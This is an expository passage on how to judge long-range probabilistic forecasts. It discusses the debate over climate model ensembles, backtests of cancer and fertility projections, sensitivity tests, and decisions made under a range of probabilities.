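Some climate scientists and philosophers argue that researchers should not use ensembles of imperfect models to assign probabilities to the distant future. Stainforth, Allen and colleagues (2007), in *Confidence, uncertainty and decision-support relevance in climate predictions*, point out that a forecast of an unprecedented climate is an extrapolation that no record can confirm, and that all climate models share known errors. An ensemble's distribution also depends on which versions of a model the researchers chose to run, and nobody knows how to sample fairly from all possible models.

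The way an ensemble is sampled can change the share of runs that pass a given threshold. Suppose warming equals 4 °C divided by a feedback parameter between 1 and 4, so warming is between 1 and 4 °C. If the ensemble samples the parameter evenly, one third of the runs warm by more than 2 °C. If it samples warming evenly, two thirds do, although both choices look neutral. Stainforth and colleagues conclude that such an ensemble shows a range of outcomes that planners can't dismiss, and that the real uncertainty may be wider.

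*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) argues that small errors in a model's equations can make its forecast probabilities misleading. It imagines a forecaster who has unlimited computing power and a perfect description of the uncertainty about the starting state, but whose equation for a fish population is very slightly wrong. The forecast distribution is close to the true one at first, but after several time steps it puts high probability in the wrong places. Bookmakers who set their odds by it tend to go bankrupt, and running a larger ensemble doesn't help. Frigg, Smith and colleagues applied the argument to the UK's 2009 climate projections, which gave probabilities for 25 km squares late into this century.

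Goodwin and Winsberg (2016), in *Missing the Forest for the Fish*, reply that the fish example concerns the exact state of a system at a particular time, whereas climate projections mostly concern how long-run averages respond to greenhouse gases. Averages can be stable even when individual paths are not. The failure of one slightly wrong model also doesn't show that a given climate model fails for a given quantity and period. Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2019), in *An antidote for hawkmoths*, argue that the mathematics does not establish that small errors in equations usually ruin forecasts quickly.

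The reply is strong for global average temperature, which depends on the planet's energy balance, and weaker for rainfall in a particular valley. It doesn't solve the problem of missing outcomes that Stainforth and colleagues raised. Weather models also have wrong equations, but forecasters can correct their forecast distributions every few weeks, which nobody can do for 2100.

In its 2013 report, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change took the range that held the middle 90% of the models' projections of warming by the end of the century and called it only "likely", its term for a probability of at least 66%. If the distribution is normal, this allows for a standard deviation up to 1.7 times that of the models' projections. The panel based the size of that allowance on expert judgement, not on a record of errors.

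### Substitutes for a track record

Backtests from past dates are the closest substitute for missing outcomes. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* used data up to 1987 to forecast cases about ten years later for 200 combinations of sex, cancer type and Nordic country. The 95% intervals contained only 52% of the outcomes. Coverage was 84% for the quarter of forecasts with the fewest cases and 26% for the quarter with the most. Chance variation matters most when counts are small, so the intervals probably accounted for this variation but not enough for changes in trend.

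A successful backtest is weaker evidence than a failed one. The people who build the model already know what happened, as with the test years in the VIEWS challenge, and they tend to drop designs that would have failed. The test also covers only one stretch of history. In *Long-term probabilistic temperature projections for all locations*, a model fitted to data from before 2000 had close to the stated coverage for 2001–2019 across the whole map. But those places share one global climate, so they are not independent tests, and the model's projections run to the end of the century, far beyond the test period.

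A backtest is more demanding when it checks aggregates as well as single places. *Probabilistic projection of subnational total fertility rates* scores forecasts for single regions and for the average across each country's regions. Scoring the average also tests how well the model links the regions.

**Checks on shorter horizons** provide more outcomes, but they can miss errors that matter at longer horizons. In the growth simulation, ignoring uncertainty about the trend lowered coverage from 90% to 89% after one year and to 58% after 50 years. Detecting the one-point shortfall with 80% power would take more than 5,000 independent yearly outcomes. Short checks are most useful when the same source of error dominates at both short and long horizons.

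A long-range forecast can build up a track record before its final date if it includes distributions for earlier dates and defines its outcomes precisely. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* cites a 1964 forecast of a central data storage facility "with wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet could make this forecast true in different decades, depending on whether wide access means thousands, millions or billions of users.

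**Sensitivity tests** change a model's structure or priors and measure how far the forecast moves. They need no outcomes, and they identify the assumptions most worth debating, such as the long-run level of fertility or the shape of the time-horizon curve. If the forecast barely moves, it is robust only to the alternatives that were tested.

When reasonable models disagree and the data don't show which is best, a range of probabilities reflects the uncertainty better than a single number. In the earlier example of an aid agency, moving supplies costs $50,000 and prevents a loss of $10 million, so acting is worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above 0.5%. If the models' probabilities run from 1% to 5%, the agency should act whichever is right, and averaging them wouldn't change the decision. If they run from 0.1% to 5%, the models disagree about whether to act, but the agency can compare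 the possible mistakes. Acting when the chance is 0.1% wastes an expected $40,000, while failing to act when it is 5% costs an expected $450,000. An agency that wants to limit the expected cost of its worst mistake would move the supplies.
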